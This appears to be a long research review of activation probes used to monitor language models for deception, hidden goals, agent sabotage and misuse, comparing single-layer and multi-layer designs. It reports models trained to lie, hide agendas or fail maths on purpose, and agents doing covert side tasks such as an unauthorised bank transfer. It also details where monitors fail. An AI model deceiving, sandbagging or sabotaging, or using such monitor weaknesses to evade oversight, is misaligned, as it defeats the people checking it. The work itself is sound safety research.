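Suppose a deception probe has an AUROC of 0.95 at layer 20, where researchers trained it, and 0.55 at layer 40. The feature's direction may have changed, unrelated variation may be obscuring it, or the information may no longer be in this token's vector. Retraining the probe at layer 40 on the same examples helps distinguish these cases. If the new probe reaches 0.95, the feature is still linearly readable, but along a different direction. If the new probe also fails, a linear monitor won't work at that layer, although the information may still be recoverable by other means.

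Retraining a probe for each layer takes little compute, because a single forward pass produces the vectors for every layer and the labels stay the same. A monitor should therefore have its own weights and threshold for each layer it reads. If the new weights have a low cosine similarity to the old ones, comparing two probes trained on separate halves of the data at one layer shows how much of the difference is noise.

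It also makes sense to choose a layer within a block where the direction is stable, such as layers 29 to 59 for preference in Gemma-3-27B. Choosing a slightly wrong layer there matters little, and agreement between neighbouring layers suggests that their probes detect the same property. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, as Henry's comparison at similar depths suggests. Researchers also have to find the block separately for each feature and model, since a deception direction may stabilise at different layers from a preference direction.

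## At which depth deception and other safety features can be read

In most published layer profiles for deception and related features, probes perform near chance in the early layers, do best between a third and three quarters of the way through the model, and then stay level or get slightly worse.

### Deceptive arguments

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had six models write short persuasive arguments for answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, law and nutrition. An argument counted as deceptive if it defended the wrong answer. Four of the models were Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two were DeepSeek versions trained further for reasoning. (The abstract also mentions Llama models, but the methods section lists only these six.)

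Logistic regression probes, one trained at each layer on the vector of the argument's last token, had an accuracy near 50% in the early layers. Accuracy peaked about two thirds of the way through the model and then declined slightly. The peak was below 70% for the smallest models, around 80% for the Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and around 90% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

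The models had instructions to defend a particular answer, so the label records only whether that answer was false. A probe that detects false claims would score just as well on this label as one that detects an intention to mislead.

Boxo and colleagues also asked how many directions encode deception. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the largest Qwen model and the larger DeepSeek model.

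There are probably fewer distinct features than rounds, because a probe trained on a few hundred examples only approximates the best direction. If its cosine similarity with that direction is 0.9, removing the probe's direction leaves 44% of the gap between the classes, which the next probe can use. Still, a retrained probe could detect deception in these models if a later layer cancelled only one direction.

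### Two monitors for the same 80-layer model

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) probed Llama 3.3 70B at a much earlier layer, 22 of 80 (a depth fraction of 0.28). They trained the probe on simple factual statements, presented as if the model had made them after being told to be either honest or deceptive. They tested it on very different material, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

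*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on such datasets, but that it often flags fiction and role-play as deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried difference-of-means and sparse autoencoder features, but logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated text, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). A reproduction in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 87% of the positives at a 1% false alarm rate.

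*Censored LLMs* swept over layers and instructions for a similar truthfulness probe on Qwen3 32B and chose layer 47 of 64, a depth fraction of 0.73, so 0.28 is not a general rule.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained it on conversations written by GPT-4o and chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation on the same data, without using the test datasets. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly, but they used layer 31 because an earlier run had favoured it.

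Across six new datasets, many of them real conversations or medical records, the mean AUROC was above 0.91. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%. The probe also reacted to single words. It flagged a harmless message about picking up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when McKenzie and colleagues deleted "emergency".

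The gap between AUROC and detection rate can be much wider. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of a Gemini agent through GLM-4.7-Flash and used a probe at layer 27 to detect falsified claims. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the positive transcripts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 56.8% at 2%. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, that AUROC would imply a detection rate of about 71% at 1% false alarms. A few neutral turns with very high scores could explain the difference, since they would raise the threshold but barely change the AUROC.

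### Known facts and solvable problems

A model that denies knowing a fact is lying only if it knows that fact, so a monitor for such lies needs to detect knowledge. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked models about obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia and sampled eight answers per question. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, and compared known facts with those the model never got right. For each of three models, they trained probes at every layer on 5,000 facts, using the last token before the answer.

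The best AUROC was 0.953 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 in Gemma 4 31B. In all three models, performance reached a broad plateau around the middle layers. Question length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.58 and topic popularity at most 0.60, so neither explains the result.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested models on maths problems, some of them unsolvable because they were contradictory or lacked essential information. One probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and another predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable in its answer. In most models, both probes did best in the middle to late layers and then levelled off or declined slightly.

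| Feature | Model | Best layer | Depth fraction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Llama 3.3 70B | 30 of 80 | 0.38 | McKenzie and colleagues |
| Known fact | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 32 | 0.50 | Aijaz and colleagues |
| Known fact | Gemma 4 12B | 33 of 48 | 0.69 | Aijaz and colleagues |
| Known fact | Gemma 4 31B | 39 of 60 | 0.65 | Aijaz and colleagues |
| Solvability | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 32 | 0.50 | Xiros and colleagues |
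| Solvability | Qwen3 4B | 18 of 36 | 0.50 | Xiros and colleagues |
| Solvability | Qwen3 30B | 36 of 48 | 0.75 | Xiros and colleagues |
| Solvability | Gemma 4 31B | 36 of 60 | 0.60 | Xiros and colleagues |

The best depth seems to depend on the model at least as much as on the feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for known facts and for solvability both peak at layer 16. Probes for false answers peak near layer 14 in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026). *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) used layer 15 for deception because earlier work had found that probes there transferred best between datasets. Across models, however, the best layer for solvability alone ranges from 0.50 to 0.75 of the model's depth. This evidence covers few models, and when probes perform similarly across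 many layers, the exact position of the peak is partly noise. Still, the best layer for one feature looks like a reasonable first guess for another feature in the same model.

### Which tokens the probe reads

A profile also depends on the token position. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether the final answers of seven reasoning models would be harmful. The probes read the prompt and the chain of thought that these models write before they answer. To avoid choosing a layer, the researchers combined several, which did about as well as the single-layer probes or slightly better.

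The choice of tokens mattered far more. A probe on the last token had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.91 for averaging over all tokens and 0.925 for taking the maximum of each feature over the tokens. The last-token score was unstable. It changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1.

McKenzie and colleagues also got poor results from the last token, but Boxo and colleagues found that it worked better than combining tokens. In Boxo and colleagues' experiment, the last token came after a complete argument for a single answer, so the model had already processed everything relevant. In the middle of a chain of thought, the latest token may be a comma in an unrelated calculation.

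How well a probe can read a feature also changes as the model writes. In the reasoning models that Xiros and colleagues tested, solvability was readable from the start of the chain of thought and stayed about equally readable throughout. The model's eventual verdict was harder to read at first but gradually became easier to read than solvability. Layer profiles measured early in the text and near the answer could therefore rank these two features differently.

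### Why performance rises

Part of the rise follows from the architecture. In Aijaz and colleagues' experiment, the last token before the answer is part of the chat format and is the same for every question, so the AUROC at layer 0 has to be 0.5, as they found.

Any later rise in probe accuracy is ambiguous, since the model may be working out whether it knows the fact or only moving that information from an earlier token. Probes on the question's tokens could help distinguish the two. A probe that averages over a whole response may start above chance, because honest and deceptive responses may use different words.

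It also seems plausible that more complex features form later. Li and Subramani's probes could identify a word's base form in the earliest layers, while deception and solvability become readable only in later layers. But the evidence for a finer ordering is weak. Spotting a contradiction in a maths problem seems more complex than recognising a familiar fact, yet in Llama 3.1 8B both peak at layer 16, and in Gemma 4 31B solvability peaks three layers earlier. None of these works varied a feature's complexity while keeping the model, token position and text style fixed, so this explanation remains an inference.

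### Do late layers turn towards the output?

The usual explanation for the late decline is that the last layers prepare the next token and discard other information. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) provide the best early evidence in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors if it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high when the prompt mentioned Bob.

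"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" studies models finetuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The paper trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's answer matches the truth, so a probe could learn to detect either. When tested on Bob's prompts, probes from the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, while probes from later layers sometimes followed the model's false answer.

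A probe could still read the truth from the late layers. When Mallen and colleagues trained one on Bob's prompts with the correct labels, its AUROC at the final layer was 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's prompts.

A toy example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the stream stores the truth in one entry and the model's coming answer in another, each with noise of standard deviation 1. In a middle layer, the gap between "true" and "false" is 3 in the truth entry and 1 in the answer entry. In a late layer, it is the other way round. A difference-of-means probe trained on Alice's prompts uses the gaps as its weights. Now test it on Bob's prompts where the model's answer is wrong, which reverses the gap in the answer entry:

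middle layer: 3·3 − 1·1 = 8

late layer: 1·1 − 3·3 = −8

The noise in the score has a standard deviation of √10 in both cases, so the AUROC is 0.96 in the middle layer and 0.04 in the late one. The truth entry alone would still give an AUROC of 0.76 in the late layer. On Alice's prompts the two probes perform identically, so an ordinary layer profile would not reveal the late-layer failure.

Later work on models without this artificial training supports the distinction between the information a model holds and the answer it is about to give. Xiros and colleagues found that the directions for solvability and for the model's verdict were related but distinct, with cosine similarities between 0.26 and 0.65. When a model made up an answer to an unsolvable problem instead of rejecting it, the verdict probe's score changed more than the solvability probe's.

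Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied models that deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. They computed an activation direction from questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. Halfway through the model, this direction separated false denials from identically worded honest ones in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth, so in some models knowledge can be read while the model denies having it.

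These results don't establish why probes retrained at every layer perform worse towards the end. If the last layers mainly represented the model's verdict, Xiros and colleagues' verdict probes should have peaked there, but they didn't. The last layers may still shift towards representing the next token, which in a long solution usually has little to do with the verdict. Dilution could also produce a slight decline. Mallen and colleagues did show that late probes can switch from tracking the truth to tracking the output when the two differ, which is when a lie monitor has to work.

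### How much the choice of layer matters

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B using Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' general method. They varied the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements, the tokens included and the layer, then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
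| Instructions in the system prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens included | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The layer's share is small partly because of which layers were tested. In Gemma 2 9B, these were layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, all between about half and three quarters of the depth. If three such layers had average AUROCs of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, and the choice of prompt spread the results around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, the layer would explain less than 1% of the variance. Adding three early layers where every probe is at chance would raise the layer's share to 69% and lower the prompt's to 16%. The finding therefore means only that the choice of layer matters little within the right region.

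Within that region, the direction a probe learns seems to be the bigger problem. With the standard instructions, Natarajan and colleagues' probe at layer 20 had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. Its worst result was 0.374, on a test where models under pressure contradict facts they know. But probes trained directly on each dataset at the same layer reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of that performance may come from quirks of the datasets, but layer 20 clearly contained enough information to separate the classes.

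Yoo and Skapars found the same at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios, and it had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider trading datasets and 0.606 on a sandbagging dataset. Probes trained on those datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95.

Restricting the role-play probe to 14 or 15 well-chosen principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. Choosing these components required labelled examples from the test domain. When a language model chose them from descriptions instead, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. These gains came without changing the layer.

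Sometimes the choice of layer makes a large difference. Al Zami and colleagues report that a standard probe at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on the false denials about hazardous questions, so it usually ranked the lies as more honest than the honest answers. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked them well, but it may have been responding to wording. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, and checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. The middle-layer probe also caught none of the lies at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

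### Why choosing the best layer inflates results

If researchers use the same examples to choose the best layer and to report its score, that score will be too high on average, because the chosen layer probably did well partly by chance.

Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.8, and the test set contains 50 deceptive and 50 honest examples. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.045. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 layers would score about 0.89 on average. But neighbouring layers contain similar information and are tested on the same examples, so their errors are correlated. If the 32 layers behave like five independent ones, the best would still score about 0.85 on average. With 2,500 examples per class, as in Aijaz and colleagues' experiment, the standard error is below 0.01, so choosing the best layer inflates the score very little.

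Even with a larger test set, researchers have another advantage over someone who deploys a monitor, because they can pick the layer that suits a particular dataset. The deployer has to choose a layer before knowing what kind of error or lie will come. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable* reports the best layer separately for each combination of model and dataset. It averages over three training runs, which reduces noise but doesn't remove this advantage. Al Zami and colleagues openly label two of their layers as chosen after they had seen the results.

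Natarajan and colleagues' results suggest how large this advantage could be, although they concern prompts and not layers. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset after the fact raised the mean AUROC by 0.108, while choosing a single prompt with separate validation examples raised it by 0.032. Much of the difference is probably real specialisation, since the best probe on half of a dataset also came first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. But designers can use this specialisation in a monitor only if they know which kind of deception to expect.

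To avoid both problems, researchers can choose the layer on training or validation data, as McKenzie and colleagues did, and then test it once on a kind of deception that played no part in the choice. Mallen and colleagues propose a rule for cases where no examples of lying are available. It selects the earliest layer l that satisfies

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 · (AUROC_max − 0.5),

where both values come from validation data of the same kind as the training data, and AUROC_max is the best value at any layer. If the best layer reaches 0.98, the rule takes the first layer with at least 0.956. On a broad plateau, it therefore picks a layer near the start, where a probe is less likely to have learned the model's output instead of the truth. With this rule, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions after training only on Alice's easy ones. They proposed the rule after seeing that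 middle layers transferred better in these same models, however, so that result isn't an independent test of it.

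## Monitors that read several layers at once

A monitor that reads several layers doesn't depend on its designers picking the right layer in advance. It can also average out errors, but only to the extent that the errors differ between layers.

### What averaging can gain

Suppose there is a probe at each of k layers, every probe separates honest from deceptive inputs equally well (with the same d'), and the errors of any two probes have correlation ρ. Averaging the k scores leaves the gap between the class means unchanged. If each score has a variance of 1, the average has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, so averaging multiplies d' by

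√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

The table applies this to six layers that each have d' = 1.5.

| Error correlation ρ | Factor | d' | AUROC | Positives caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer only | 1 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.64 | 0.88 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.96 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 0 | 2.45 | 3.67 | 0.995 | 91% |

A high correlation limits the gain from adding more layers. As k grows, the factor approaches 1/√ρ. For ρ = 0.8, this limit is 1.12, and six layers already reach 1.10.

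Probe errors at different layers are likely to be highly correlated, because the residual stream carries old noise forward along with old features. If independent noise makes the spread along a fixed direction grow by 4.5% per layer, the rate at which GPT-2 XL's stream grows, the errors in scores have a correlation of 0.8 when they are five layers apart and 0.5 when they are 16 layers apart. Errors should be less correlated for probes whose directions change between layers.

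If later layers only dilute a feature, a monitor gains nothing by reading them in addition to the layer that writes it. For example, a feature might have d' = 2 at the layer that writes it and d' = 1 sixteen layers later, with an error correlation of 0.5. The best weighting then gives the later layer zero weight. A plain average of the two scores has d' = 1.73, which is worse than the first layer alone.

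A layer that contains no trace of the feature can still greatly improve a monitor that combines it with a later layer. Suppose a score has d' = 1.5 after the model has written the feature, and an earlier score has d' = 0 but shares most of the noise (ρ = 0.8). Subtracting 0.8 times the earlier score from the later one raises d' to 2.5 and the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.96. A plain average doesn't remove the shared noise, so the monitor has to learn how to weight the scores. The learned weights work only while the noise in deployment resembles the noise in training.

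### Ways to combine layers

The simplest design trains one probe per layer and averages their outputs. Another concatenates the vectors from several layers and trains a single linear probe on the result. This probe also computes a sum of per-layer scores, w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + b, but its weights are trained together, so it can learn subtractions like the one above.

A monitor that reads several layers at once has a longer input, which makes overfitting easier. *ForeSight* (2026) tested this on Mistral-7B by predicting from its activations whether a response would be harmful. A classifier trained on the full hidden states (131,072 numbers) had a mean F1 score of 80.0, where F1 combines the share of positives caught with the share of flags that are correct. Keeping only the 49,799 most informative numbers raised the score to 86.7.

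Other designs let the weight of each layer depend on the input. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) treats one token's vectors at successive layers as a sequence, like words in a sentence, shrinks them, and feeds them to a small transformer with one or two layers. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) introduced the axial probe, which extends this to many tokens. Each of its four blocks attends first across tokens within each layer, then across layers within each token. With six layers and 1,000 tokens, this takes about a sixth as many comparisons as attending over all 6,000 vectors at once. For a model with vectors of 4,096 entries, the axial probe has about 7.3 million parameters, compared with about 25,000 for six linear probes.

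### One layer against many

*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) has the cleanest comparison, because it varied the number of layers while keeping the detector's design and training the same. Going from one layer to three raised the AUROC for unsafe responses from 0.9648 to 0.9677, and for hallucinations from 0.775 to 0.796. Using eight layers raised the AUROC for hallucinations only to 0.799. The single layer was apparently the final one, so part of the gain from using three layers may come from reading a better layer rather than more layers.

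Larger reported gains are harder to interpret. *ForeSight* had a mean F1 of 73.1 on Llama 3.1 8B, against 59.9 for the probe reported as the best single-layer one. But a probe on the last layer scored 60.9, so the reported best layer was not the best on these tests. *ForeSight* also selects features, which the single-layer probes did not. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), combining layers beat the best single layer by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found that reading many layers improved the detection of harmful agent behaviour by less than one point over its existing ensemble of probes, and required more computation.

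Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, made the broadest comparison, covering nine models of 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven collections of safe and unsafe prompts. They trained a linear probe at every layer on the prompt's last token, and a second logistic regression to weight the probes' scores. The combined scores had a mean AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.941 for the best single layer, chosen on validation data. This is an improvement of about 8% in d'. If all layers were equally good, the formula would give an error correlation of about 0.86 between them.

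The gain looks bigger at low false-alarm rates. At a 3% false-alarm rate, Sim and Park's own detector, which summarises the per-layer scores (AUROC 0.955), caught 64% of unsafe prompts, compared with 56% for the best single layer. If the scores were normally distributed, the difference in AUROC alone would produce a gain of about 7 points, so most of the 8-point gain reflects the same small improvement.

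Reading several layers helped more on unfamiliar data. When Sim and Park trained on six collections and tested on the seventh, the mean AUROC rose from 0.842 for the best single layer to 0.889 for the weighted scores. The gain ranged from 0.013 on one collection to 0.130 on another. A plausible reason is that the layer that did best on six collections often isn't the best for the seventh. If so, reading several layers helps more by reducing the harm from a poor choice of layer than by cancelling noise.

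The method used to read each layer also mattered. When the combined detector used difference-of-means directions instead of trained probes, its AUROC on familiar data was only 0.911, below that of the best single layer. On unfamiliar collections its AUROC was 0.889, matching the version with trained probes. Trained probes separated the classes about 2.6 times as widely as difference-of-means directions in training, but kept only 43% of that separation on a new collection.

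### Does the change between layers carry a signal?

A monitor that reads several layers could also track how a score changes with depth, which might be informative. For example, a prompt might score as harmless at layer 10 but closer to unsafe by layer 30.

Sim and Park tested this by splitting their features into groups. One group described position, such as the final score and the share of layers on the unsafe side. Another described drift, or how far the score moved towards the unsafe side between consecutive layers. The position features alone reached an AUROC of 0.954. Adding the drift features raised it by 0.001, and by at most 0.002 in three harder tests. A recurrent network trained on the changes in the token's vector from layer to layer reached 0.945, which was lower than the AUROC from simply weighting the scores.

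Unsafe prompts thus mostly stay on the unsafe side through many layers, as expected if the feature persists. The result also suggests that subtracting an earlier layer's noise helps little here, perhaps because each layer's probe has already learned to cancel what it can. This may not apply to deception. Whether a prompt is unsafe is a property of the input, but a lie may form partway through the model's computation, in which case the change at that depth could matter more. Sim and Park tested only single prompts, before the model had written anything.

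### Detecting sabotage by agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested multi-layer probes on a much harder task. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a statement that the model has reason to believe is false. In most of the transcripts, the falsehood is visible from the context. For example, an assistant gives a wrong answer, then says yes when the user asks whether it answered accurately.

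They trained four kinds of probe on FIBS, all of which read the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. Two of them read a single token and average the outputs of separate probes for each layer. One uses linear probes and the other uses small neural networks. The axial and covariance probes read all tokens of the final user and assistant turns. The covariance probe joins the six layers' vectors at each token, compresses them to 64 numbers, and uses both the average of these numbers and how they vary together across tokens.

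The tests used agents that had an ordinary task and, in some episodes, a hidden side task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to pay back friends after a holiday, and the agent also schedules a transfer to someone else's account. After each step, the experimenters appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". They labeled every step from the first side-task action onwards as positive.

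On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of such scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, and the best text monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning had 97.7%. On BashArena, where agents do system administration, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. Both comparisons are for Qwen3.5-397B. The difference is clearer at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate on BashArena, the covariance probe caught 73% of the positive steps and the text monitor caught 35%. Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds on the test data itself, which a deployed monitor can't do. On BashArena they also had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, because the more general question produced too many false alarms.

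These results don't show how much reading six layers helps compared with reading one, because the agent tests included no single-layer probe. The tests do compare different ways of using the same layers. The table gives the share of positive steps each design caught on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Probe | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Average of linear probes | 16% | 46% |
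| Average of small neural networks | 31% | 39% |
| Axial | 61% | 30% |
| Covariance | 65% | 29% |

The elaborate probes were far better on one model and clearly worse on the other. On held-out FIBS transcripts, the axial probe on Qwen3.5-397B's activations had an AUROC of 0.998, while the single-layer linear probes averaged 0.925. Much of the advantage on familiar data didn't transfer to the agents, where the four designs were within 0.05 of each other for most of the larger models.

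More training data helped more consistently. Increasing the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised the AUROC in all twelve combinations of three models and four probes, mostly by less than 0.03. With 39,000 transcripts, it made almost no difference whether they came from 14 or all 28 of the dataset's families.

### Detecting hidden goals

The strongest case for multi-layer probes seems to come from models that deny a goal they have. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that single-layer probes do badly on such models. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to hide something. One version assumes that the user is a woman, adapts its answers accordingly, and denies knowing the user's gender. The assumption appears in its chain of thought, which is evidence that the denial is a lie.

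Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left alone, for which chance is 0.5. A probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.85 on models told to lie to 0.52 on the trained ones. A probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the problem was the threshold. Both probes still had a median AUROC of 0.75, so they ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but the cut-off set on ordinary conversations no longer suited these models. (Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' released code set its threshold. Correcting it lowered the original probe's detection rate at 1% false alarms from at least 96% to 73%.)

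They suggested multi-layer probes as one possible remedy. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this on seven of the same trained models and compared AUROCs.

| Probe | Four models with hidden habits or agendas | Two gender models | Model that fails maths on purpose | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues, one layer | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Linear, best single layer, trained on FIBS | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
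| Axial, six layers, trained on FIBS | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The second row gives each column's best result from the four deeper layers. The median at the worst of these layers was 0.74. At the best layer, a single-layer probe trained on FIBS closes more than half of the gap between 0.75 and 0.94. That part of the gain may come from the training data, or from the different questions and honest examples in the two experiments. The rest reflects the combined effect of six layers, many tokens and millions of extra parameters. If the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging six layers that each have an AUROC of 0.86 would give only 0.88, so the extra tokens and parameters would have to account for most of the remaining gain.

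A second test suggests that capacity plays a smaller role. When the experimenters appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?", the median AUROC over eight models was between 0.89 and 0.91 for all four designs. Attention across layers and tokens then performed almost no better than a plain average of linear probes. A comparison of that average with each of its individual probes on the same input is missing.

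The headline AUROC for hidden goals, 0.997, comes from the eighth model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so. For the other seven models, the axial probe's AUROC on this input ranged from 0.63 to 0.94. Using the model's own probabilities for admitting or denying that it had lied takes much less compute and did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the two methods caught medians of 39% and 40% of the lies.

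Reading more layers also can't reveal a belief that isn't active. The axial probe's worst result, an AUROC of 0.63, was for the model that deliberately fails at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues also gave this model's activations to an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With access to all 64 layers at every token, the oracle reached an AUROC of 0.80, but it caught only 6% of the lies at a 2% false alarm rate. When the conversation already contained an example of the model answering a maths question wrongly, the axial probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 while reading the same layers. The model may not have represented its habit until it came up in the conversation.

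### What laboratories run

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both developed probes for production, but they made different choices about which layers to read. Both sets are designed to detect misuse by users, not deception by the model.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one layer from the middle of the model, and the improvements came from more varied training data and from how the probes combine tokens. The MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions, because averaging over tokens can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Passing only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, gave fewer errors than using that model on every request, at about a fiftieth of the cost. These findings informed probes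 that Google has deployed in Gemini, although attackers who adapt to the probes still often succeed.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's probes, which combine activations from several layers and did worse with fewer. A linear probe screens all traffic for content related to weapons of mass destruction and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. The treatment of tokens also mattered. During training, they average the scores over a sliding window so that one odd token can't cause a whole conversation to be flagged. The full system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and in 1,700 hours of attempts to bypass it, nobody found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

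Reading extra layers adds almost no compute for a linear probe. In an 80-layer model with 70 billion parameters and 8,192-entry vectors, a linear probe on every layer needs about 655,000 multiplications per token, roughly 0.001% of the model's own total. Storing and moving the vectors requires more resources, as do larger detectors, which is why *SingProbe Technical Report* uses three layers. Extra layers improve detection only slightly on familiar data, so a designer who already has one reasonable middle layer should probably first improve the training data and how the probe handles tokens, then add a few widely spaced layers to protect against kinds of deception missing from the training data.

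## Which changes to the stream reach the output

A probe can read a feature that later layers never use, as Barez and colleagues warn. To find out whether a feature still affects the output, one has to change the residual stream and follow the change through the remaining layers.

### Following a small change through the layers

For very small changes, a table called the Jacobian describes what a layer does. The entry in row i and column j is the change in output coordinate i per unit of change in input coordinate j. For a layer that adds f(h) to the stream,

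J(l) = ∂h(l+1)/∂h(l) = I + ∂f/∂h,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the Jacobians of layer l and all layers after it gives

P(l) = J(L−1) · … · J(l+1) · J(l)

for a model with L layers. A small change δ made just before layer l becomes P(l)δ in the final stream.

Such a matrix stretches some directions more than others. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular input directions. The effective rank estimates how many of these directions matter:

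p_i = σ_i² / Σσ_j²

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. The values 2, 1, 1 and 1 give 3.2, and 10, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.2, even though vectors along three of the four directions keep their original length.

Small differences in how much each layer stretches different directions compound over many layers. Suppose every layer stretches one direction by a factor of 1.2 and leaves a second unchanged. The effective rank of a single layer is 1.97. After 32 layers, a change along the first direction is about 340 times as long as it was at the start, and the effective rank of the product is 1.00. A change along the second direction keeps its original length, but its share of the total response is negligible.

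### Seven directions out of 4,096

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They did this at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, averaged each layer's Jacobian over the passages, and multiplied the layer averages together.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436, while the product over all 32 layers has an effective rank of 6.7. So about seven of the 4,096 possible directions for a change at the input dominate the response at the end. In Gemma 4 E4B, the product over all 42 layers has an effective rank of 5.9. The effective rank falls most steeply in the early layers, so a change made halfway through the model reaches the final stream along more directions than one made at the start.

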